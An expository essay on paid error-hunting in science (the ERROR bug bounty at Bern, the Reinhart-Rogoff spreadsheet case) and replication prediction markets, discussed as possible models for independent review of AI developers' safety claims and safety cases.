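# Paid error-hunting and replication markets in science as precedents for reviewing AI safety claims

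## What these schemes pay for, and what an AI safety claim is

Paid error-hunting rewards people who find mistakes in published research. Replication markets let people bet on whether repeating a study will produce the same finding. The best-documented examples are ERROR, a bug bounty for published papers at the University of Bern, and SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that gathered forecasts about thousands of claims in the social sciences. Both grew out of a worry that science corrects its mistakes too slowly and too much by luck. Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish claims about how safe those systems are, and someone outside the company has to be able to check those claims. Paid error-hunting and replication markets are relevant to this newer problem too.

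### Why errors get past reviewers

The usual safeguard is peer review, in which a few other researchers read a manuscript and advise the editor before a journal publishes it. In most fields the manuscript is all they read. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (2008) pointed out that reviewers seldom have the data or the software code, so they cannot check the most important parts of the analysis, and would hardly have the time if they could. In *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* (2025), most of the interviewees who had reviewed papers did not ask authors for code or data, because the conferences did not require it. Some medical journals retain statisticians as reviewers, but *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* (Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as not widespread.

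*CODECHECK*, a proposal for running authors' code during peer review, describes how the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them out for review. Twenty-one were withdrawn, and 19 of the other 20 were rejected. Some authors may have had innocent reasons for withdrawing, so these figures don't measure how many papers were wrong. Data are often unavailable after publication too. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers that the SCORE teams assessed.

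Reviewers also miss errors in plain view. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, describes an experiment with reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The experimenters put nine major errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they caught between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. Reviewers are even less likely to catch a mistake in a spreadsheet they never open.

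Some errors are found later, but Elson, Hussey and colleagues say in *ERЯOR*, their summary of the Bern project, that most of these are found by coincidence. Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads the project, gives a famous example from economics in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024).

### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a short paper on how fast economies grow at different levels of public debt. They sorted each country's years into four groups by debt-to-GDP ratio and compared average growth. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged roughly 3 to 4% a year in the three lower groups and −0.1% in the highest, where debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted budget cuts took up the figure. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan in the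 US House of Representatives cited no other evidence on what high debt does to growth.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper for a class assignment to try to replicate a published result. He couldn't, and both he and his professors assumed that the mistake was his, according to the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but without the exact series, years and methods behind the published numbers. Herndon found the cause only after they sent him their working spreadsheet in April 2013. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that a formula in the spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, so the average covered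 only 15 of the 20 countries.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, put the slip's own effect on average growth in the high-debt group at only 0.3 percentage points. Herndon and colleagues corrected that average from −0.1% to 2.2%, and most of the difference had two other causes. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They had also given each country equal weight however many years it spent in the group, so New Zealand's single remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years.

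The missing years and the equal weights were choices, and Reinhart and Rogoff defended them. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they conceded the spreadsheet error outright but said the years were missing because they had not yet vetted the data. They argued that equal weights keep a few countries with long spells of high debt, such as Greece, from dominating the average. The errata show how much the results depend on such choices. Once the missing New Zealand years are included, growth in the high-debt group is either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical series is used for that country.

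The authors stood by their conclusion. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) wrote that the link between high debt and lower growth "still stands" and complained that the critics had passed over the paper's other estimates, including a median that was never negative. He has a point, since even the critics' own figures show slower growth above the 90% line (2.2%) than just below it (3.2%). But their figures don't show growth falling below zero, the result that had made the paper striking. Anyone with the file can confirm the row range in a minute, but people still disagreed months later about whether it mattered, and nobody had the job of settling the question.

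### Three kinds of check

Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025) note in passing in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors, that researchers have loosely used the words for repeating a study. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the SCORE studies, distinguishes three checks, and one imaginary study can illustrate them all.

Suppose 200 students watch a lecture, half of them taking notes by hand and half on laptops. A week later, the students who wrote by hand score 10 points higher on a test, and a paper concludes that handwriting helps memory.

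**Reproducibility** means that the same analysis, run on the same data, gives the reported result. A checker runs the author's code on the original test scores and sees whether it gives the reported 10 points. If it gives 6, there was an error somewhere between the analysis and the published paper.

**Robustness** means that the result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. Say the author dropped 15 students who arrived late and compared raw scores. Another analyst keeps the latecomers and adjusts for the students' earlier grades, and the gap shrinks to 2 points, too small to tell from chance. Neither analyst has made a mistake, but the conclusion depended on a decision that could have gone the other way.

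**Replicability** means the finding appears again when someone repeats the study on new data. Suppose a second team recruits 500 students at another university and runs the experiment again. The gap may vanish even if the original code had no errors and every reanalysis of the original scores agreed, because the first 200 students may have shown the gap by chance.

Reinhart and Rogoff's paper shows how the narrowest of these checks can miss an error. Their spreadsheet closely reproduces the published numbers because it contains the same faulty formula that produced them, so a checker who only reruns the file will pass it. To catch the error, the checker has to compare what the formula does with what the paper describes. The argument over country weights, by contrast, was about robustness, and inspecting the formula would not have resolved it.

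### A demonstrated error and a probability

These schemes pay for two different things. One is a demonstrated error, which is a specific fault described in enough detail for someone else to confirm it. An error bounty pays for this, and pays more for more severe errors. *Growth in a Time of Debt* used the wrong range of rows in a spreadsheet formula, which is the kind of error a bounty would have covered.

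AI tools have made it much easier to find possible errors to submit for such a bounty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30; together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal to anyone paying by the error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of the rate. It describes a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and run on published AI papers, and reports that human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263. About one flag in six was wrong, so a bounty needs an adjudication process to decide whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether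 it earns payment.

Money can also buy an estimate of the probability that a finding would fail a new test. A prediction market is one way to get this estimate. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a stated event happens. If the event is "the handwriting result appears again with 500 new students" and the contract trades at 30 cents, the price can be read as a 30% probability that it will. A trader who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The price alone doesn't show whether traders are responding to a suspicious sample size, a gut feeling about the topic or knowledge of an unpublished failed attempt.

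Whether a paper contains an error is a separate question from whether its result will replicate. The handwriting study might have correct code and a result that was due to luck, in which case an error-hunter who checks the code and data finds nothing to claim, while a good forecaster gives it poor odds of replicating. Or the code might drop three students by accident even though the effect is real. The two schemes also cost money at different points. Confirming an error takes access to the materials and an expert's time. Forecasters can cover many papers because they need only the published text. But settling a forecast takes a resolution, the observed outcome that decides who was right, and someone has to run the new study to get it.

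### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim here is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks some dangerous capability, or that the developer can train or deploy it at acceptable risk. A safety case develops such a claim into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that in such industries the document stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired.

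*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition of a safety case into four parts: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The argument must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The objective must be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, so a record of having followed a standard or run the latest tests does not qualify. The scope must state the conditions under which the safety case holds.

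Here is an invented example. A developer wants to offer a chatbot, Model M, on its website.

- **Top claim:** offering Model M on the website does not appreciably raise the risk that an amateur breaks into a hospital's computer network.
- **Sub-claim:** Model M cannot give an amateur enough help to break into such a network.
- **Evidence:** in a two-day trial on a mock hospital network, 2 of 30 amateurs with Model M got in, and so did 2 of 30 amateurs with only a search engine.

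The sub-claim is capability-based, which is a common type. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims found in the literature by type and gives capability-based claims their own category.

The three checks apply fairly easily to the evidence. An outsider could recount the break-ins from the trial's logs, analyse partial progress through the network instead of complete break-ins, or run the trial again with 60 new amateurs. An error-hunter might show that the scoring script ignored everything after the first day and so missed five successes with Model M. A forecaster might estimate a 40% chance that a larger trial would find that the model helps.

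AI safety claims raise two problems that are less familiar from science. First, the evidence can be accurate and still not support the claim. The trial gave its amateurs two days, for example, while real attackers may have months. Rerunning the numbers won't reveal this flaw, because it is in the argument. Second, the developer is claiming that an effect is absent. Researchers usually want to show that an effect exists, and a small or clumsy study makes that harder for them. In a safety case of this sort, a weak test helps the developer. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily miss the effect even if Model M helped attackers considerably. Schulte and colleagues remind reviewers that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none, so a reviewer has to ask whether the test could have found the danger.

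### Four questions for every scheme

Any scheme for paid checking has to settle four matters, which are used here to compare the schemes with one another and with outside review of AI safety claims.

A scheme can pay for a confirmed error, a disputed choice that changes the result, or an accurate forecast. The row range in the Harvard spreadsheet was clearly an error but barely affected the result, while the weighting was debatable and changed it a great deal. The rules on what earns payment therefore influence which kind of problem people look for.

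Someone must decide whether a flaw is real and how serious it is, or whether a new study supports or contradicts the original. Authors and critics each have an interest in the outcome.

Checkers need the skill to find a problem and the standing to report it. Herndon, a student checking the work of two famous professors, spent a semester thinking the mistake was his.

A checker may have access to the published text, the data, the code or, in the case of AI, the model itself. Herndon could not reproduce the result from the public data, and he got the file he needed only because the authors agreed to send it.

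## The ERROR bug bounty for published research

Herndon found the mistake in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet because of a class assignment. ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) looks for such mistakes deliberately, by paying specialists to check influential papers, mainly in psychology. Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern started it in February 2024 with the psychologist Ruben Arslan, who had earlier announced, in *Bug Bounty Program*, a bounty on errors in his own papers. They took the idea from the software industry, where companies such as Microsoft and Google pay outsiders who report security holes in their products.

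Software companies use bug bounties to find faults in their own code, but ERROR pays for faults found in other people's work. It therefore has to win those people over first, and several of its rules make sense only for that reason. Besides catching errors, the organizers want to learn which types of error occur and how often, estimate whether paying for error detection is worth the cost, and make researchers more open about mistakes, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. They planned to review about 100 papers by January 2028.

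### One paper from invitation to verdict

The first paper to go through the process was about the go/no-go task, a common psychology experiment for studying how people suppress an action. Participants press a button when one signal appears and hold back when another does. Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands*, argued that many common versions of the task don't reliably create an urge to press, which leaves participants with much less to suppress. Wessel also surveyed earlier studies and found that about 40% of them had set up the task badly.

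ERROR selects papers for their importance, judged mostly by citations. In 2024 its organizers were looking for papers published since January 2015 in respected psychology journals and still cited regularly. They wanted the largest effect for their effort, and an error does more damage in a paper that many others build on. They don't let authors nominate their own papers.

Jan Wessel still had a large say in which of his papers was reviewed. He told The Transmitter in *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he had gone to college with Elson, who wrote to invite him, and that they then discussed which paper would suit. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that if a reviewer found a massive error, everyone would know it was his and no former student still looking for a permanent job would suffer.

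Authors must next consent to the review, provide their data and code, and commit to act on what ERROR recommends. Elson says consent is needed for a practical reason, because in psychology the authors are often the only people who have the materials. He also thinks researchers would not tolerate the project without it. George Washington University's *European academics seeking investigators* (2024) similarly says that consent keeps the atmosphere positive.

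ERROR then chooses a reviewer, and the authors may not nominate one. Elson asked Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University who had worked on the same subject. Reviewers look for mistakes in the code, discrepancies between the code and the paper's description of it, statistics that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. Poldrack said this was quite unlike ordinary peer review, because he was closely checking whether what Wessel had done was correct, not criticizing the design or the interpretation.

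Poldrack focused on the survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of its papers. He found a coding mistake in one figure, relevant papers that Wessel's search had missed, and values that Wessel had copied wrongly. None of this affected the results.

Authors can choose to reply to the report. Wessel went further and had his trainees recheck every paper in the survey. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. He then ran a simulation to estimate how many mistakes might still have been missed. According to Nature, it gave a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data set. The Transmitter reports a narrower estimate from him, a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error and so never noticed it.

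If the remaining mistakes are independent of one another, a 96% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of only about three in a large table of hand-copied numbers, and they could easily be as harmless as the ones Poldrack found. Still, a good verdict from ERROR doesn't certify that a paper is free of errors, particularly when the reviewer has sampled a tenth of the material.

An ERROR official called the recommender weighs the reviewer's report and the authors' reply, then gives a verdict. The verdict depends mainly on whether an error affects a core conclusion of the paper. ERROR publishes the report, any reply and the verdict on its website, and asks authors to acknowledge the errors whenever they discuss the paper in future. The errors in Wessel's paper were minor. He reported them to the journal's editor, who decided that they didn't warrant a correction.

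### What ERROR pays

Nature gave the following rates in August 2024.

| Who gets it | What for | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking a paper | up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Bonus for errors, larger for more severe ones | up to 2,500 |
| Authors | Providing data and answering questions | 250 |
| Authors | Extra if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | 250 |

Nature's wording leaves it unclear whether 2,500 francs is the limit on the bonus or on everything a reviewer can earn. In two other accounts, it applies only to the bonus. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024) describes a fee of up to 1,000 francs plus a bonus of up to 2,500. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports an extra US$2,835, about 2,500 francs at the time, for a reviewer whose work leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. This reading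 is more likely, and it means a reviewer can earn at most 3,500 francs.

The minimum payment is less certain. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that finding nothing pays US$285, or about 250 francs, which suggests that the basic fee also varies. Horizons' *Mistakes for sale* gives a range of 250 to 2,000 francs for finding a mistake, which matches neither of the other accounts.

The University of Bern funded the project with 250,000 francs over four years, or 2,500 francs a paper for 100 papers. At the full rates, a paper with no errors costs 1,500 francs (1,000 for the reviewer and 500 for the authors), and a paper with an error that earns the top bonus costs 3,750 (3,500 for the reviewer and 250 for the authors). If every paper were one or the other and the whole grant went on these payments, ERROR could afford the top bonus for 44 of the 100 papers. If a fifth of the grant went on running the project,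 the number would fall to 22, and smaller bonuses for smaller errors would reduce it further. The budget can therefore cover a fair number of top bonuses, but only for a minority of papers.

Whether these sums can attract good reviewers depends on what they earn. Wessel thought that $1,000 for trying to find a bug in a paper could work for a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year. That is nearly a week's pay for the postdoc, but it would mean much less to a senior professor.

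### A major error in a study of police killings

The most serious error that ERROR has reported was in *Disproportionate Use of Lethal Force in Policing* (Hehman, Flake and Calanchini, 2018), which tested whether US police kill disproportionately many Black people in places where residents hold stronger racial biases. The data on deaths came from the Guardian's database of people killed by police between January and September 2015. The paper measured bias using about 1.9 million results from an online implicit association test, which infers a person's attitudes from how fast and accurately they sort faces and words into categories.

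They scored each metropolitan or similar area by subtracting the percentage of Black people in the population from the percentage of Black people among those killed by police. They then ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, on 135 areas. The implicit prejudice of White residents was the only factor with a statistically significant link to the score (p = .031). They concluded in the abstract that White residents' implicit prejudices and stereotypes predicted disproportionate killing "beyond major demographic covariates", meaning after accounting for income, education and similar factors.

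The problem was that the score subtracted the Black share of the population (P) from the Black share of people killed (K). Subtracting P removes the influence of population only if K rises by one percentage point whenever P does. In the paper's averages, Black people made up 22.76% of the deaths and 11.76% of the population. K was therefore roughly twice P, which suggests a steeper relationship.

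Suppose K were exactly twice P everywhere. In an area where 5% of residents are Black, the score would be 10 − 5 = 5. In an area where 20% are Black, it would be 40 − 20 = 20. Black residents face the same relative risk in both places, yet the second area's score is four times as high. Now suppose that White residents of areas with larger Black populations also score higher on the prejudice test. The regression will then show an association between prejudice and disproportionate killing, even though prejudice makes no difference in this example. Including P in the regression as a separate variable would help to separate the effect of prejudice from that of population share. Hehman and colleagues included segregation, violent crime, unemployment and many other variables, but not the Black share of the population.

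The verdict, published as *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, was that the original score did not adequately adjust for the Black share of the population. In a reformulated model that adjusted for it better, the link between prejudice and killings was no longer significant. The recommender called this a Major Error that affected a core conclusion. But White residents' tendency to associate Black people with weapons, measured in the paper with a separate test in 81 areas, still predicted killings after the adjustment.

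Hehman and colleagues' code did what the paper described, so the problem was that the result wasn't robust. They had done several robustness checks and reported that the result held when they expressed the disproportion as a ratio instead of a difference. But a ratio is unstable when deaths are so few. If 2% of an area's residents are Black and the police killed one person there, the ratio of K to P is either 0 or 50, depending on whether that person was Black.

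No one was appointed to settle the dispute over Reinhart and Rogoff's country weights. ERROR gives that job to the recommender, who in this review treated a poor choice of statistical model as an error because the choice had changed the conclusion.

The recommender advised the authors to ask the journal for a correction, but none appears to have followed. ERROR has no power to order one, and as Wessel found, an editor can decline even when the author raises the matter. ERROR posted the report on its website and on PsyArXiv, a public archive for psychology papers, and put the supporting materials online, but a reader who finds the original paper on the journal's site may never learn of the review.

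### The papers with minor errors

ERROR's other published verdicts have been milder. One concerned a well-known paper, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach et al., 2019), which compared how much people thought they knew about genetically modified food with how much they did know. For most people the two rose together, but among the strongest opponents the relationship reversed. The pattern appeared again in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy, though not for climate change.

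ERROR found minor errors, some of them probably typing mistakes. Its report suggested that authors could avoid such problems by having an independent researcher try to reproduce their results before submitting a paper. A reader quoted the report in the comments under *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and took the suggestion as a sign that science was heading for ever more supervision by experts. Gelman thought that was excessive. He called ERROR a demonstration project worth trying, and said people could expand it if it proved useful.

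In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer had to repair the authors' code before it would run. The main results then matched the published ones, apart from rounding differences, some discrepancies in effect sizes and a typo. The authors promised to post cleaned data and working code. Anyone can now reproduce this highly cited paper computationally, which nobody could have done a year earlier. A count of errors would miss this benefit. The paper's 2014 date also shows that ERROR has not strictly followed its rule that papers must have been published since January 2015.

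*Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* reviews a paper that used machine learning. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, reran the whole analysis. He found small mistakes, such as that the paper reported 38 predictors when the model had 40 and didn't explain how missing values were handled. He also found choices that a careful analyst would now make differently, including a way of testing the models that could make them look too accurate. The conclusions still held because the authors had also tested their models on a separate sample of people.

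Joel and colleagues' paper and Hehman and colleagues' paper both contained debatable statistical choices, but they received different verdicts because only one paper's conclusions survived. ERROR grades an error much more by its consequences than by whether it was a slip or a decision. Under such a rule, a reviewer might have earned a smaller bonus for finding Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet slip than for challenging their choice of weights.

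### Finding authors and reviewers

ERROR has had more trouble getting authors to take part than finding errors. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to reviews of only 17 (13%). At that rate, ERROR would need to select almost 800 papers to reach 100 reviews.

Outright refusal seems to have been a small part of the problem. Elson told Nature that few authors answered his e-mails. Of those who did, some had lost the data and some said they couldn't show it to a third party for legal reasons. Elson said that the legal problem has technical solutions but that he doesn't press the point.

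The early response was better. ERROR had sent almost 60 invitations by May 2024, according to the article by Elson quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*. A month later The Transmitter reported one finished review and 12 under way, so authors had already agreed to reviews of at least 13 papers. By August the number of papers had more than doubled, but consents had risen only to 17. Some authors may have been slow to answer. The team may also have approached the most sympathetic people first, as it did with Wessel.

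Reviewers are scarce for different reasons. They have to understand the methods, and Hussey thinks they may need more technical knowledge than the authors because they need a sense of which errors are likely. They must also have no conflict of interest with the authors, but in a small field the people who know the methods best have often worked together or competed. Many suitable candidates are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who could damage their careers by publicly faulting a senior colleague. Hussey said the team tries to account for this imbalance in seniority when matching reviewers with authors.

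Training more people is the longer-term answer. Hussey began teaching a master's course on error detection at Bern in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar course at a summer school in July 2024.

The reviews have come slowly. Reaching 100 papers in four years would take about one review every two weeks. In August 2024, with one review published, Hussey expected to post three more the following month. In July 2025 Elson gave the total as four, when a project on schedule would have had about 35. If ERROR continued at the pace of its first 17 months, it would have finished about 11 reviews by January 2028.

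The organizers have not updated that count of four, but it must have grown, since five verdicts are described here. The target of 100 still looks out of reach unless the pace has changed a great deal. Meanwhile, the organizers applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for money to extend the scheme to AI research, hoped to take on medical research as well, and considered reviewing papers before publication. Elson also tried to interest two German funders in paying for reviews of the research they support. He argued that when a project contains an error, its funder loses both the money spent on it and the chance to fund a better one.

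### Problems with the design

Asking authors for consent makes it hard for ERROR to measure how common errors are, which is one of its aims. Authors who reply to the e-mail, still have their data and are willing to show it to a stranger probably expect to do well. Their papers are likely to have fewer errors than average, though nobody knows how many fewer. Elson accepts that the consent requirement will leave many highly cited papers unexamined.

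The sample is also tiny. One major error in four reviews is a rate of 25%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. More reviews would narrow that interval but would not remove the bias. Suppose ERROR had reviewed all 17 papers whose authors had agreed by August 2024 and had found major errors in four. The rate for all the selected papers could still be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 117 had a major error, to 90%, if they all did.

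ERROR could avoid asking for consent by reviewing only papers whose data and code are already public. Elson thinks sharing in the field is too poor for this to work. It would also introduce a different bias, since researchers who share their files may well be more careful than those who don't. Asking for consent helps most with the project's aim of making researchers more comfortable with having their mistakes pointed out, because an author who has agreed to a review is more likely to respond as Wessel did.

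The payments to authors look odder, because authors receive an extra 250 francs if the reviewer finds nothing serious, which gives them a financial interest in a clean result. The organizers pay authors because they think researchers have little to gain and much to lose from having their work checked, so few will cooperate without some reward. The extra payment is small compared with the embarrassment of a public report, so it is unlikely to tempt anyone to hide a serious error who wasn't already tempted. Authors also receive it in full if the reviewer finds only minor errors, so they lose no money by admitting a small mistake. This fits Elson's view that most papers contain some errors and that minor ones don't cancel a paper's contribution.

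The reviewer's incentives matter more, because the sums are larger. A bonus that rises with severity could lead a reviewer to exaggerate. Commentators in Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* worried that people might hunt for errors for profit instead of science. The basic fee eases this pressure, since a reviewer who finds nothing still gets paid, and the recommender can reject an inflated claim. The pay also doesn't depend on how much of a paper the reviewer checks, so someone who has found only small mistakes in the first tenth, and expects only small ones in the rest, has little financial reason to continue.

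Outright fraud is less of a concern. A reader of Gelman's blog asked whether an author might plant an error, have a friend report it and share the money. Elson replied that the author would have to hide the error, wait for the paper to become influential, and then damage it for a few thousand francs. The pair could collect at most 3,750 francs. ERROR also bans authors from nominating their own paper or reviewer, which makes the scheme harder.

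The weakest part of the design is that the people who run ERROR also judge the results. According to the University of Bern page, the project decides how severe a reviewer's findings are, and the verdict affects what both sides earn. Finding serious errors would help the organizers persuade funders that error detection is worth paying for. But they also need authors to volunteer, and a reputation for harshness would make that harder. There is no reason to think these opposing interests cancel out. The line between minor and major errors has also been changing, since the Hehman verdict refers to the project's guidelines as "emergent".

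Keeping the judging in-house has practical advantages. Someone has to pass questions between reviewer and authors, and a small project with four years of funding could hardly set up a separate panel for a few dozen disputes. The main safeguard is that ERROR publishes the reasoning along with the verdict. For the police killings paper, for example, readers can compare the two statistical models and judge which one deals properly with population, without having to trust the recommender.

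## The first prediction markets on replication

ERROR pays reviewers for mistakes they can point to, and its recommender judges how much those mistakes matter. A prediction market on replication needs little such judgment, because the result of the new study settles the bets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions in his 1995 paper *Could Gambling Save Science?* Apart from a laboratory trial, little came of the idea until November 2012, when Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues opened markets on psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. They reported the results in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015).

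### How the market sets a price

Dreber and colleagues used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its prices as people buy. In an ordinary market, a buyer has to find someone who wants to sell at the same moment. With fewer than 50 active traders at a time and more than 20 studies to bet on, a trader could easily have found nobody to trade with. The program sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it fails.

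The program sets its prices with a formula of Hanson's called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, they have paid for them according to the cost function

C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b is a constant that the organizers choose. A trader who buys shares pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next "yes" share is e^(y/b) divided by e^(y/b) + e^(n/b), and the prices of a "yes" and a "no" always add up to $1. A larger b makes prices harder to move.

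Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are $0.50, and C is 100 · ln 2, or 69.3. A trader thinks the replication has a 70% chance of failing, so she buys "no" shares until the price of a "yes" share falls to $0.30. This takes 84.7 shares. C rises to 120.4, so she pays $51.1, or about 60 cents a share. If the replication fails, she collects $84.7, a gain of $33.6. If it succeeds, she loses the $51.1. By her own estimate, her expected gain is 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or $8.2.

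If she kept buying until the price of success reached 0.20, her expected gain would shrink to $5.4, because each extra share would cost more than the 70 cents she thinks it is worth. A trader who doesn't mind risk therefore does best by moving the price exactly to her own probability, which is the main reason to read the price as a probability. A cautious trader, or one who runs out of money, will stop sooner.

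If a second trader thinks the first was wrong and buys 84.7 "yes" shares, he pays $33.6 and brings the price back to 0.50. The market maker has collected $84.7 from the two traders and owes $84.7 whatever the outcome, so they are betting against each other. The sponsor loses money only if the price ends closer to the correct answer than it started, and makes money if it ends further away. The most it can lose on one study is b · ln 2, or $69.3, which happens when traders become certain of the correct outcome.

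These figures are realistic, since Dreber and colleagues also set b at 100. They gave each participant $100 to trade with, and someone who spent it all on one study could move that study's price from 50% to 82%. There were 47 active traders in the first set of markets and 45 in the second, held in 2014. Their stakes came to $9,200, and the market maker could lose at most another $3,050 on 44 studies, so the payouts could not exceed about $280 a study. That is much less than ERROR pays for a review, but it excludes the cost of the replications, which other people were already paying for.

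### The four early projects

Four large replication projects had prediction markets attached, and the organizers ran them in much the same way. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which later pooled the results, reports that the organizers recruited mostly academics through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. Participants first filled in a survey, giving their own probability that each finding would replicate, and then traded for about two weeks. They could read the original papers and the plans for the replications. The organizers gave them tokens to trade with and later converted the winnings into cash, so participants did not risk their own money.

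The 2012 and 2014 markets covered studies from three leading psychology journals. The traders were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, and the money came from three Swedish foundations and the US National Science Foundation. A replication succeeded if it found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as strong would turn up less than one time in 20 if there were no real effect. For one study that had originally found no effect, success meant finding none again. The replicators finished 41 of the 44 studies in time, and 16 succeeded. If a final price above 50% counts as a forecast of success and one below 50% as a forecast of failure, 29 of the 41 forecasts were correct.

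Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, did the same for 18 experiments from two top economics journals. They invited members of an experimental economists' mailing list and the editorial boards of economics journals to trade, and 97 people did. The project's funders included the Sloan Foundation in the US and research funders in Austria and Sweden. Eleven of the 18 findings replicated under the same rule.

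Forsell and colleagues ran the third set of markets, which covered 24 findings from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. With so many participants, even a tiny effect could pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the project used a stricter one, which Gordon and colleagues give as p < 0.0001.

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 21 experiments from these two prestigious general science journals. They first collected a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If a finding did not replicate, they added participants until the combined sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size, then tested again. Thirteen of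 the 21 findings replicated.

The table uses Gordon and colleagues' counts, which leave out one of the 41 psychology studies because it had no survey data. The last column shows how many outcomes in each project someone would have predicted correctly if they had known which outcome would be more common and predicted it for every study.

| Markets | Findings | Replicated | Correct by market | Correct by survey | Correct by commoner outcome |
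|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 | 25 |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| All | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 | 62 |

### What a score of 73% is worth

The markets predicted 75 of 103 outcomes correctly, or 73%. That is well above the 51% someone would have scored by predicting failure every time. The margin over the 60% in the last column is smaller, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that most of the economics findings would replicate and most of the psychology findings would not.

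A high score can also come entirely from the base rate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) makes this point about social psychology, where only about 25% of findings had replicated. Someone who always bet on failure would be right 75% of the time without being able to tell a good study from a bad one. In the economics markets, every final price was between 59% and 94%, so traders in effect predicted that all 18 findings would replicate, and their 61% accuracy was just the share that did.

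Gordon and colleagues also sorted the findings by the p-value in the original paper. About 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28% of the rest. These rates and the total of 50 successes imply that 34 of the 46 findings in the stronger group replicated, while 41 of the other 57 failed. Someone who knew nothing about psychology or economics, and predicted success only when p was 0.005 or less, would therefore have been right 75 times, as often as the markets were. The traders could see the p-values too, and may have been relying on them.

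The prices did contain more information than that rule. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.581 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.456 for the two groups of p-values. Some of the difference is expected, because a price can take any value between 0 and 1 and the rule only sorts findings into two groups.

The low prices could have helped someone decide which papers to check first, but a high price was weak evidence that a finding was sound. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate. Of the 72 priced at 50% or more, only 47 replicated. The mean price was 63%, but 49% of the findings replicated, so the traders were too optimistic on average.

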